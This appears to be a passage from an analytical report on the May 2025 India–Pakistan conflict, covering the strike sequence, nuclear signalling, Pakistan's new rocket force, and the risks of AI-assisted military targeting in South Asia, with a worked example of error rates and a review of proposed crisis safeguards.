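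India answered on the morning of 8 May with Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones, which circle until they detect a radar and then dive into it. India said it had knocked out an air-defence radar at Lahore and that its response was "in the same domain, with the same intensity" as Pakistan's attack. But Pakistan had publicly denied sending any drones, so the Pakistani public saw the Indian reply as fresh aggression. Clary adds that even Pakistanis who believed India's account might have thought that attacks on Lahore and Karachi were out of proportion to raids on smaller Indian cities. Each radar India destroyed also made a larger air attack easier, so Pakistani commanders had reason to wonder whether India was matching their raids or preparing for something bigger.

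In Kashmir the two armies fired artillery, mortars and some tank guns, mostly from fixed positions. The conflict killed fewer than 200 people. More than 50 of them, and perhaps most, died near the Line of Control. Neither army tried to take territory permanently, and their troops did not exchange fire south of Kashmir.

### Air bases and a ceasefire, 10 May

On 9 May, American officials received alarming intelligence, which they have not described. Vance called Modi at about 9.30 that evening, Indian time, to warn of a high risk of dramatic escalation. Clary suggests the United States had seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles, or perhaps changing the readiness of its nuclear arsenal.

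The heaviest exchange came overnight. Pakistan launched larger attack drones and Fatah-I and Fatah-II missiles, its first use of conventionally armed ballistic missiles against India. India struck at least eleven military sites. Ladwig describes two waves of strikes. Between about 2 and 5 a.m., India hit the Nur Khan air base near Islamabad, the drone base at Murid and three other airfields. At around 10 a.m., it hit runways at Sargodha, an F-16 maintenance hangar at Jacobabad and a hangar for airborne radar aircraft at Bholari. The American analyst Jeffrey Lewis judged that the strikes had damaged the bases without disabling them.

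Some of the targets were close to Pakistan's nuclear forces. Nur Khan is in the same military district as the Strategic Plans Division, whose offices are just over a kilometre away. A rumour spread that India had hit a suspected nuclear store in the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha. The Indian Air Force denied it, and Clary found almost no evidence for the rumour in May 2025. Ladwig later reported that satellite images had confirmed strikes on the entrances to underground complexes near Murid and Sargodha, and that the Sargodha complex reputedly holds some of Pakistan's warheads. He found no evidence that India was aiming at nuclear weapons, but a Pakistani officer at the site could not have known what India intended. The strikes are also hard to reconcile with Ladwig's conclusion that India deliberately avoided targets near nuclear facilities.

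At 7.30 a.m. in Pakistan, Reuters reported that, according to the military, the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use. By 10.30 the defence minister had denied that any meeting was scheduled. The announcement was the most open nuclear signal of the four days, and Clary judges that there was less nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises. Meanwhile, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir. Clary thinks that during that call or soon after it, Munir agreed to seek a ceasefire. If so, Pakistan decided to stop before it could have known how much damage its missiles had done.

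According to a timeline that Indian officials reportedly gave to parliament, Pakistan's director of military operations first telephoned his Indian counterpart at 9.15 a.m., Indian time. The Indian officer did not take the call, officially because he was in meetings. If that time and Ladwig's are both right, India launched its second wave after Pakistan's army had begun trying to call. The two officers agreed on a ceasefire at 3.30 p.m. Two hours later, President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire and credited American mediation. India denies that the United States mediated.

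Several claims about the fighting remain in dispute.

| Subject | Rival claims | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the strikes of 7 May | Pakistan: 40 civilians. India: over 100 terrorists | Clary doubts that many militants were there, given Pakistan's warning time |
| Indian aircraft lost on 7 May | Pakistan: six. India gave no figure at the time | Ladwig: at least two. Clary: up to four |
| Cause of the losses | Pakistan credits better awareness of the electronic battlefield; India denies that Chinese PL-15 missiles hit their targets | An American official credited a Chinese-made J-10 fighter. Ground-based missiles or friendly fire are also possible |
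| Damage to Indian bases | Pakistan: major damage at 15. India: limited damage at four | Satellite images show almost none |
| An Indian S-400 air-defence unit at Adampur | Pakistan: destroyed. India: the attack failed | Clary found little or nothing to support Pakistan |

### Bounded punishment

Ladwig calls India's method "bounded punishment". The attacker carries out a planned series of precise strikes over several days, with tight limits on the targets, area and duration. The strikes are meant to hurt the opponent enough to change its behaviour without giving it cause to use nuclear weapons. The method goes beyond a one-night reprisal such as Balakot, but it doesn't try to wear down the enemy's armed forces. Ladwig thinks it requires accurate weapons, reliable intelligence on targets, and agreement between politicians and commanders on how far to go. India's army later said that AI tools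 had helped with the intelligence.

Cold Start had similar aims, but it was meant to put pressure on Pakistan by capturing land that India could later hand back. Missile strikes capture no land, so they only put pressure on Pakistan if it fears more of them. They are also much easier to stop, because no division has to withdraw under fire. And they fall far short of the first of Kidwai's conditions for nuclear use, the conquest of a large part of Pakistan.

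They also gave Nasr nothing to aim at, since India sent no armoured columns.

But long-range strikes also carry a nuclear risk. The missiles of 10 May landed close to the headquarters that runs Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, and Ladwig acknowledges that Pakistan could mistake damage near such sites for an attempt to disarm it. Cold Start might not have avoided this danger, since French had expected a ground offensive to require attacks on air bases too. Ladwig treats Sindoor as an improvisation that may or may not become doctrine, and he does not claim it will deter further terrorism.

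### Whether deterrence failed

Many Indians concluded that Pakistan had been bluffing. The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026) describes Pakistan's promise to go one step further than any Indian attack as "nuclear blackmail". It suggests that Pakistan held back its tactical nuclear weapons because the Indian Air Force had shown how deep it could strike. A simpler explanation is that those weapons are meant to stop an invading army, and no Indian army had crossed the border. CLAWS's *Pakistan Army Rocket Force Command Signals A Doctrinal Shift* (2026), from an Indian army think tank, argues that Pakistan's deterrence had failed. It quotes a Strategic Plans Division official as saying that "if force is employed, deterrence by definition has failed".

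Pakistani officers describe the same four days as a success. Kazmi (2026), in *Denying Space for War in South Asia*, argues that Pakistan's conventional response restored the balance "below the nuclear ceiling" and left India no room for limited war. The Indian aircraft shot down on 7 May support his argument, but the events of 10 May do not, because Indian missiles damaged several Pakistani air bases while Pakistani missiles caused little visible damage.

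The bluff argument is weak as well. India did not come close to meeting any of Kidwai's four conditions for nuclear use, so it never tested that threat. Its strikes did disprove the broader claim behind full-spectrum deterrence, that nuclear weapons could prevent attacks of every size. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (2026) makes this point, noting that fear of escalation did not keep India from striking Pakistan's heartland. Nuclear weapons may still have discouraged an invasion, but nothing suggests that India was planning one.

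### The return of the battle group

The Indian army kept preparing for ground attack. On 1 July 2026 six major generals took command of five new integrated battle groups and a fire support group. Business Standard's *The long overhaul* (2026) reports that each battle group will have up to 5,000 troops, with its own infantry, armour, artillery, engineers, air defence and supplies, and should deploy within 12 to 48 hours. Retired lieutenant general A K Singh told Business Standard that divisions remain suited to long wars, but short wars need smaller formations that can "create multiple pressure points".

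This force is much smaller than the one Cold Start called for. Five groups of 5,000 add up to 25,000 soldiers. The 2004 plan had eight division-sized groups, and an Indian division has well over 10,000 soldiers. The new groups also belong to 17 Mountain Strike Corps, based at Panagarh in eastern India, which the army created mainly for the Chinese border. None of them is part of a corps that faces Pakistan.

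The army tested battle groups with 9 Corps on the western border with Pakistan in 2019, and displayed others in a desert exercise in November 2025. The general who reviewed them, Dhiraj Seth, is now army chief. In July 2025 his predecessor, Upendra Dwivedi, announced a smaller formation, the Rudra brigade, which combines infantry, tanks, artillery, special forces and drones. He said the army had already converted two infantry brigades and placed them on the border. These brigades make India better able to launch small attacks at short notice, but two are too few to carry out a plan written for eight divisions.

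If the army raises similar groups opposite Pakistan, their value will depend on how fast they can move. The range is 12 to 48 hours, and Pakistan expects its own corps to be ready in 24 to 48. A group would have the lead that India lacked in 2002 if it moved in 12 hours, but not if it took 48.

Fast ground forces could also help India carry out air strikes without invading. Joshi reports that after the 2008 Mumbai attack, the army told politicians it would need several weeks before it could prudently begin operations. In his account, this ruled out even an air or naval strike, because nobody could be sure the army would cope with Pakistan's response. Battle groups ready within two days would ease that worry.

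The army's new doctrine might show which of these uses the army has in mind, but little of the text is public. The defence minister, Rajnath Singh, released the Land Warfare Doctrine on 23 October 2026. It is the first since December 2018, according to *Army set to adopt new Land Warfare Doctrine* (Rana, 2026). *Rajnath unveils land warfare doctrine at Army conference* (Daily Pioneer, 2026) repeats the official description of the doctrine as "an overarching framework" for future conflicts. That description does not show whether the army still plans limited offensives into Pakistan.

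### Pakistan's rocket force

Pakistan responded to the fighting by expanding its conventional missile forces. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif announced an Army Rocket Force Command on 13 August 2025, according to the Daily Times. The Express Tribune (2025) gives the ranges of the command's main missiles as 140 km for Fatah-1, 400 km for Fatah-2 and 750 km for Fatah-4, and says that Fatah-1 and Fatah-2 proved their precision in battle. The satellite images of Indian bases suggest otherwise, and Clary thinks it more likely than not that many or all of the missiles missed or were intercepted. Pakistan tested a longer-range version of Fatah-4 in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan test-fires extended version of Fatah-4 cruise missile* (2026).

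The new command separates Pakistan's conventional missiles from its nuclear ones. The National Command Authority had controlled both, and Pakistan had valued the resulting ambiguity, according to an article in South Asian Voices (2025). General Anil Chauhan, then India's chief of defence staff, told The Week that Pakistan set up the rocket force to end this overlap. Nasr remains under the nuclear command, according to The News' *A rocket force*. The article also says Pakistan fired none of that command's dual-capable missiles in May 2025.

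Supporters expect the change to reduce reliance on nuclear weapons. The Pakistani scholar Rabia Akhtar, quoted in Dawn's *Reimagining deterrence, 28 years after Chagai*, says it gives leaders more conventional options before they reach the nuclear threshold. The article goes further, suggesting that doctrines built around tactical nuclear weapons may no longer fit the kind of war Pakistan faces. In *Stability under Pressure*, Akhtar (2026) writes that Pakistan must keep its deterrent credible without resorting to nuclear rhetoric in every crisis.

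Another contributor to South Asian Voices warns that a clean separation could make conventional war more likely, because each side would worry less about triggering a nuclear one. An article in Small Wars Journal questions whether the separation would be visible in a crisis, when India might be unable to tell whether an incoming missile was nuclear. Both could be right, because leaders might feel safer about starting a missile exchange and then misread a launch during it.

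The rocket force gives Pakistan a better way to respond to the kind of attack India made in 2025, against which Nasr was useless. It could also fire at advancing troops, and Fatah-1 has more than twice Nasr's range. But the Fatah missiles would have to hit a moving column with conventional warheads, and their record in May 2025 gives Pakistan little reason to rely on them alone. If India does station fast battle groups on the Pakistani border, Pakistan will again face the kind of target it built Nasr to hit.

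## 2020 to 2026: AI in targeting and the time left to decide

Nasr is useful to Pakistan only if its launchers survive long enough to fire, and in 2016 French expected India to struggle to find them. In October 2025 an Indian general said that AI had helped the army locate Pakistani guns and missile units near the border during that year's fighting. Several analysts have since warned that such software could leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Others credit it with helping to contain the fighting.

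### What India and Pakistan use

Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Indian Army's information systems during Operation Sindoor, said the army had combined 23 software applications into a single battlefield picture. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) reports that small language models helped analyse the data, and that officers used AI to assess threats and review the previous three hours of fighting. Another application forecast winds up to 200 km inside Pakistan, which helped gunners aim at long range. These decision-support systems combine sensor and intelligence data and suggest targets or options to a human commander. Sahni said the army had kept a "human in the loop" throughout.

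The Electronic Intelligence Collation and Analysis System, or ECAS, brings together signals intercepted from enemy radios and radars. Engineers modified it during the operation, according to The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*. Another application, Trinetra, connects to Project Sanjay, the army's battlefield surveillance network, and helps commanders coordinate. The army also had 26 years of data on Pakistani radio emissions and on each piece of equipment's frequencies, movements and unit, going back to about 1999, the year of the Kargil war. The software combines these records with live feeds from drones, radars and satellites to estimate where a particular gun or missile unit is.

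Sahni put the system's accuracy at 94 per cent, according to The Tribune and ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation*. Rediff quotes him as saying "over 90 per cent". None of these reports defines accuracy. The figure could mean 94 per cent of the locations the software suggested were right, or that the software found 94 per cent of the units Pakistan had deployed. Software that named 100 locations and got 94 right would be 94 per cent accurate by the first definition even if Pakistan had 1,000 units on the border. It is also unclear how close an estimate had to be to count as right, and whether the army tested the software on old records or on what its strikes hit.

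Sahni promised a military language model within six months, by April 2026. The army does not appear to have announced that the model is in service. In October 2026 the headquarters that coordinates the three services signed an agreement with Sarvam, an Indian AI company, to build decision-support and target-finding tools. IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) reports that the work will use Sarvam's own language models and that humans will oversee operational decisions. The agreement runs for five years, according to Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026). The army may have a smaller model of its own, but the three services were still arranging access to a shared one that autumn.

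Pakistan has published less about its military AI. Its air force has a Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing, which works on recognising threats and combining sensor data. An April 2026 article in South Asian Voices dates the centre to 2022, but the state news agency APP (2020) and Radio Pakistan's *Air Chief inaugurates Center of Artificial Intelligence & Computing in Islamabad* (2020) both reported its inauguration on 27 August 2020.

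In February 2026 Pakistan's air force held Exercise Golden Eagle (which some writers call Gold Eagle), which focused on "AI-enabled, net-centric operations", according to APP's *PAF conducts Exercise Golden Eagle in Southern Air Command’s area*. Dawn's *PAF successfully completes ‘Golden Eagle’ training exercise* reports that commanders ran it from a new control centre in Islamabad. Later that month the air chief said that Pakistan had built its own "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it, according to ARY News' *PAF establishes unique home-grown multi-domain ‘Kill Chain’* (2026). These official descriptions do not show how much of the work AI does.

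### How AI could make a crisis worse

The main arguments appeared before either country had much of this software. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Topychkanov 2020) collects essays by eight specialists for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The contributors did not think AI could cause a nuclear war in South Asia in the foreseeable future, because neither India nor Pakistan had adopted much of it, but most thought adding AI to nuclear forces could make the region less stable.

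A faster exchange leaves less time to check whether a warning is real. Topychkanov expected immature surveillance and early-warning systems to raise false alarms, and thought India and Pakistan were too close together to double-check them. A January 2026 article in South Asian Voices says leaders are supposed to detect an attack, verify it, work out who was responsible and deliberate before they act. It argues that AI-enabled systems skip most of these steps, so a faked missile alert could set off a response before politicians understood what had happened. In *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, independent analyst Sahar Khan makes the narrower claim that commanders of automated air defences might have only seconds to verify a threat.

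Officers may also trust the software too much, a tendency called automation bias. The April article in South Asian Voices cites reports that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds checking each target suggested by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. It adds that people who rely on AI for long periods may become worse at spotting its mistakes. Khan considers the risk greatest in a crisis, when the enemy is jamming radars and sending false signals. K S Vikramaditya, an Indian navy captain who wants India to adopt more military AI, also warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Modern Warfare* that people tend to defer to automated recommendations, especially when working fast.

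Even a careful officer might confuse a conventional weapon with a dual-capable one, which can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. The April article notes that rocket, artillery and missile units can give off similar signals. Nasr, for example, uses a converted rocket-artillery launcher. India might bomb what its software had labelled as ordinary artillery, and Pakistan might conclude that India had begun to destroy Pakistani nuclear forces.

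Even software that made no mistakes could make Pakistan fear losing its nuclear weapons. Pakistan protects its missiles by moving and hiding them. Saima Aman Sial, a Pakistani researcher, argued in Topychkanov's volume that better surveillance combined with precise conventional weapons would threaten this protection. Pakistan might respond by keeping its forces at higher readiness, which would shorten the time for a decision on nuclear use. Khan makes the same argument about "use-it-or-lose-it" pressure and adds that AI could create this pressure without being part of any nuclear command system.

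Sial noted that each country would react to what it believed about the other's AI, because both keep the details secret. Sahni's 94 per cent figure could therefore alarm Pakistani planners whether or not it is true. His archive is least useful against a launcher that does not transmit by radio. The targets India is known to have hit deep inside Pakistan in May 2025 were fixed sites such as air bases, and India has not publicly shown that it can track a hidden launcher that keeps moving.

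More accurate software would reduce the risk of hitting the wrong target. It would increase Pakistan's fear of losing its launchers.

### What a 6 per cent error rate would mean

Suppose 94 per cent means each location the software nominates is right with probability 0.94. A list of 1,000 nominations would then contain about 60 errors. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in ten nominations is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46 per cent. The chance first exceeds half at twelve nominations.

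Officers check nominations before anyone fires. The table shows how much this helps, assuming for simplicity that they catch some share of the errors and never reject a correct target.

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Errors left from 1,000 nominations | Chance of at least one error among ten approved targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 46% |
| 20% | 48 | 39% |
| 50% | 30 | 27% |
| 90% | 6 | 6% |

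"Human in the loop" could describe any row of this table. Reviewers might approach the bottom row if they have time and a separate source of information, but would probably be closer to the top if they have 20 seconds and only the software's screen to go on.

Errors may not be independent either. One outdated record could cause the software to misidentify every vehicle in a battery, and Pakistan could cause repeated errors by putting a familiar radio signal on a decoy. In the extreme case, a batch of ten nominations is either all correct or all wrong. The chance of any error in the batch then falls from 46 per cent to 6 per cent, but a bad batch contains ten errors, so the average number stays the same. Clustered errors could be worse for escalation, because Pakistan might dismiss one stray missile as an accident but would be unlikely to dismiss ten. Reviewers who consult the same faulty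 archive would also miss the whole cluster.

The risk of nuclear escalation depends on how many of the errors would hit nuclear forces or kill large numbers of civilians, which the 94 per cent figure does not measure. Most might hit empty ground or a different gun from the one intended.

### The comparison with the war in Iran

Analysts point to the US–Israeli war with Iran in 2026 as evidence of how much AI can speed up targeting. The April article in South Asian Voices reports that the United States struck 2,000 targets in the first four days, reportedly with help from the Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones and other sources to identify targets. Striking that many targets in the campaign against the Islamic State took about six months, or roughly 180 days, so the article describes a "45-fold" increase in tempo.

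That figure compares two different wars, so it does not measure the effect of AI alone. Iran is a state with air bases, missile sites and factories that an attacker can list in advance, while the Islamic State was a militant group whose fighters moved among civilians. An air force would have hit Iranian targets faster even with the same software.

India's campaign in May 2025 was also far smaller, and its main strikes hit only about twenty sites. India could have drawn up such a list without AI, and political limits kept it short more than any shortage of targets did. A 45-fold increase in the supply of targets would matter only if India decided to fight a much larger war. It might also be hard to achieve. Vikramaditya says India lacks the networks and common data standards to make its sensors and weapons work as one system.

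The Iran war is more useful as a warning about old data. A US strike that reportedly relied on outdated information hit a school in Minab and killed nearly 170 civilians. The article acknowledges that such a mistake can happen with or without AI. India's archive covers 26 years, so some of its records will describe units that have moved or buildings whose use has changed. A faster campaign would leave less time to find those records before someone acted on them.

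### The case that AI aids restraint

Indian officers describe these tools as aids to human commanders. Sahni said the aim was to reduce risk to soldiers and improve decisions, with humans in control. On this view, better information lets a commander choose a smaller target, use fewer weapons and avoid civilians, which makes it easier to keep a war limited.

Sanjeev Sareen, an Indian business-school professor, gives the fullest version of the argument in *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia* (2025). He writes that AI cut the reaction time of India's air defences from minutes to seconds. He argues that it also reduced false alarms and so helped prevent escalation over misidentified aircraft. In 2019, Indian air defences misidentified and shot down one of India's own helicopters. An air-defence crew that can tell a decoy from an attack also has less reason to report a large raid to its government.

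Sareen's evidence is thin. He relied on open sources and six anonymous interviews, two of them with people who worked with companies that supply the Indian military. The open sources include the air force's own social media posts. He acknowledges that some of this material may be propaganda and that much of the relevant information is classified. He also repeats an Indian report of no significant damage to India's air or ground assets, although Pakistan shot down at least two Indian aircraft on the first night.

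He also says that the air defences moved from a human "in the loop", who controls each engagement, to one "on the loop", who supervises while the software assesses and engages threats. Sahni's assurance of a human in the loop concerned the army's targeting tools, so both accounts can be true. Sareen counts reactions within seconds as a benefit, while Khan sees them as a danger. They disagree mainly about whether a supervisor can catch a mistake in that time.

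AI could help in slower ways too. Topychkanov suggested that software for reading satellite images could help India and Pakistan interpret each other's movements correctly, perhaps under an agreement to allow surveillance flights. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia*, an essay mostly about the dangers of speed, notes that commercial satellite images helped outside governments check both sides' claims in 2019. An image showing an armoured division still in its barracks could calm a crisis if leaders have time to look at it.

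### Where the time went in 2025

India waited eleven days before responding in 2016 and fifteen in 2025, even though AI may have helped it prepare the later strikes. The record since 2016 therefore does not support the same essay's argument that technology has sharply reduced the time for diplomacy before the fighting starts. The longer wait also contradicts the claim that AI makes states skip political deliberation, at least for the decision to start a conflict.

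Any loss of time would therefore come after the first exchange, where the essay has a stronger case. It cites Rana Sanaullah, a Pakistani official, who said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos cruise missiles flying towards the Nur Khan air base were nuclear. India fields BrahMos as a conventional weapon, but the essay describes it as dual-capable, and a Pakistani radar operator could not have seen which type of warhead the missiles carried.

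The missile's speed explains most of that short warning. BrahMos covers nearly a kilometre a second, so it flies the last 40 km or so in 45 seconds. Pakistan would have had no more warning if an officer had chosen the target without AI. AI might help to identify the missile sooner, or it might misidentify it with high confidence.

Pakistan also did not have to decide on nuclear retaliation within those 45 seconds, and it waited to see what the missiles did. According to Sial, an instant launch is difficult because Pakistan keeps its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, under the control of the Strategic Plans Division. That protection would disappear if Pakistan assembled the weapons during a crisis for fear of losing them. It would also be absent at sea, where Sial expects submarines to carry missiles with their warheads already fitted.

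It is no easier to prove that AI kept the conflict limited. India's limited choice of targets and American pressure for a ceasefire can explain the outcome without AI. No public account of the four days identifies an AI error that widened the fighting or an AI warning that helped contain it.

### Proposed safeguards

Most proposals start with the hotline between the two armies' directors of military operations. The January article in South Asian Voices proposes a secure line for voice and data, staffed around the clock and connected to air force operations rooms. If one side suspected jamming or false signals, the two would exchange their raw records of radio and radar activity within 12 hours. The essay on crisis management recommends secure video calls and a separate channel for missile and nuclear incidents. Khan suggests a dedicated line for drones.

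Better equipment would not have helped on 10 May 2025, when the Indian director reportedly did not take his counterpart's first call. The radio records might also arrive too late, since the ceasefire came only about thirteen hours after India's first strikes that day. Both militaries would hesitate to share them, because the records would show what each side's sensors can detect.

A state can adopt multi-source checks without an agreement with its enemy. The April article proposes that operators confirm a target from several sources before an attack, especially if the target might be dual-capable, and that the armed forces regularly remove outdated records from their archives. Khan wants automated air defences to pause for a second confirmation when an alert is ambiguous.

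These checks take up time that the armed forces hoped to save by buying the software. A pause that is harmless before an attack on an artillery battery could be fatal when a missile is seconds away. The sources must also be independent, or they will repeat the same mistake. Pakistan could not see whether India was carrying out the checks, so they would do little to reduce its fear for its launchers. The January article suggests that a neutral third party could verify human control, but neither country is likely to open its targeting software to outsiders.

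A system for rapid clarification would let one side explain an accident before the other retaliated. In Khan's version, the two militaries would tell each other which systems had fired and what those systems had misidentified. The April article adds that they should agree in advance on which kinds of target are especially sensitive. India and Pakistan have a small precedent in a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, under which they exchange lists of sites every January. A list of mobile launchers would be harder to share because the launchers' safety depends on secrecy.

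Governments must also be willing to admit what happened. When an Indian BrahMos missile flew into Pakistan by accident in March 2022, India took two days to acknowledge it publicly. In May 2025 Pakistan denied sending drones that India was shooting down. Leaders might not believe even an honest explanation, particularly if they remember the hoax call of 2008 and know that AI can now imitate a minister's voice.

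A wider agreement on military AI looks less likely. Pakistan wants binding international limits on autonomous weapons, while India prefers voluntary norms. Neither has supported letting machines decide on nuclear use, so Khan proposes that both publicly pledge to leave that decision to humans. The pledge would be easy to make, but nobody could verify it, and it would not cover the conventional targeting that worries her most. Malinda Meegoda, a Sri Lankan contributor to Topychkanov's volume, thinks any such measures should be legally binding because political promises are too easy to evade. India also plans for war with China, so it has little reason to accept limits on its AI that do not bind Beijing.
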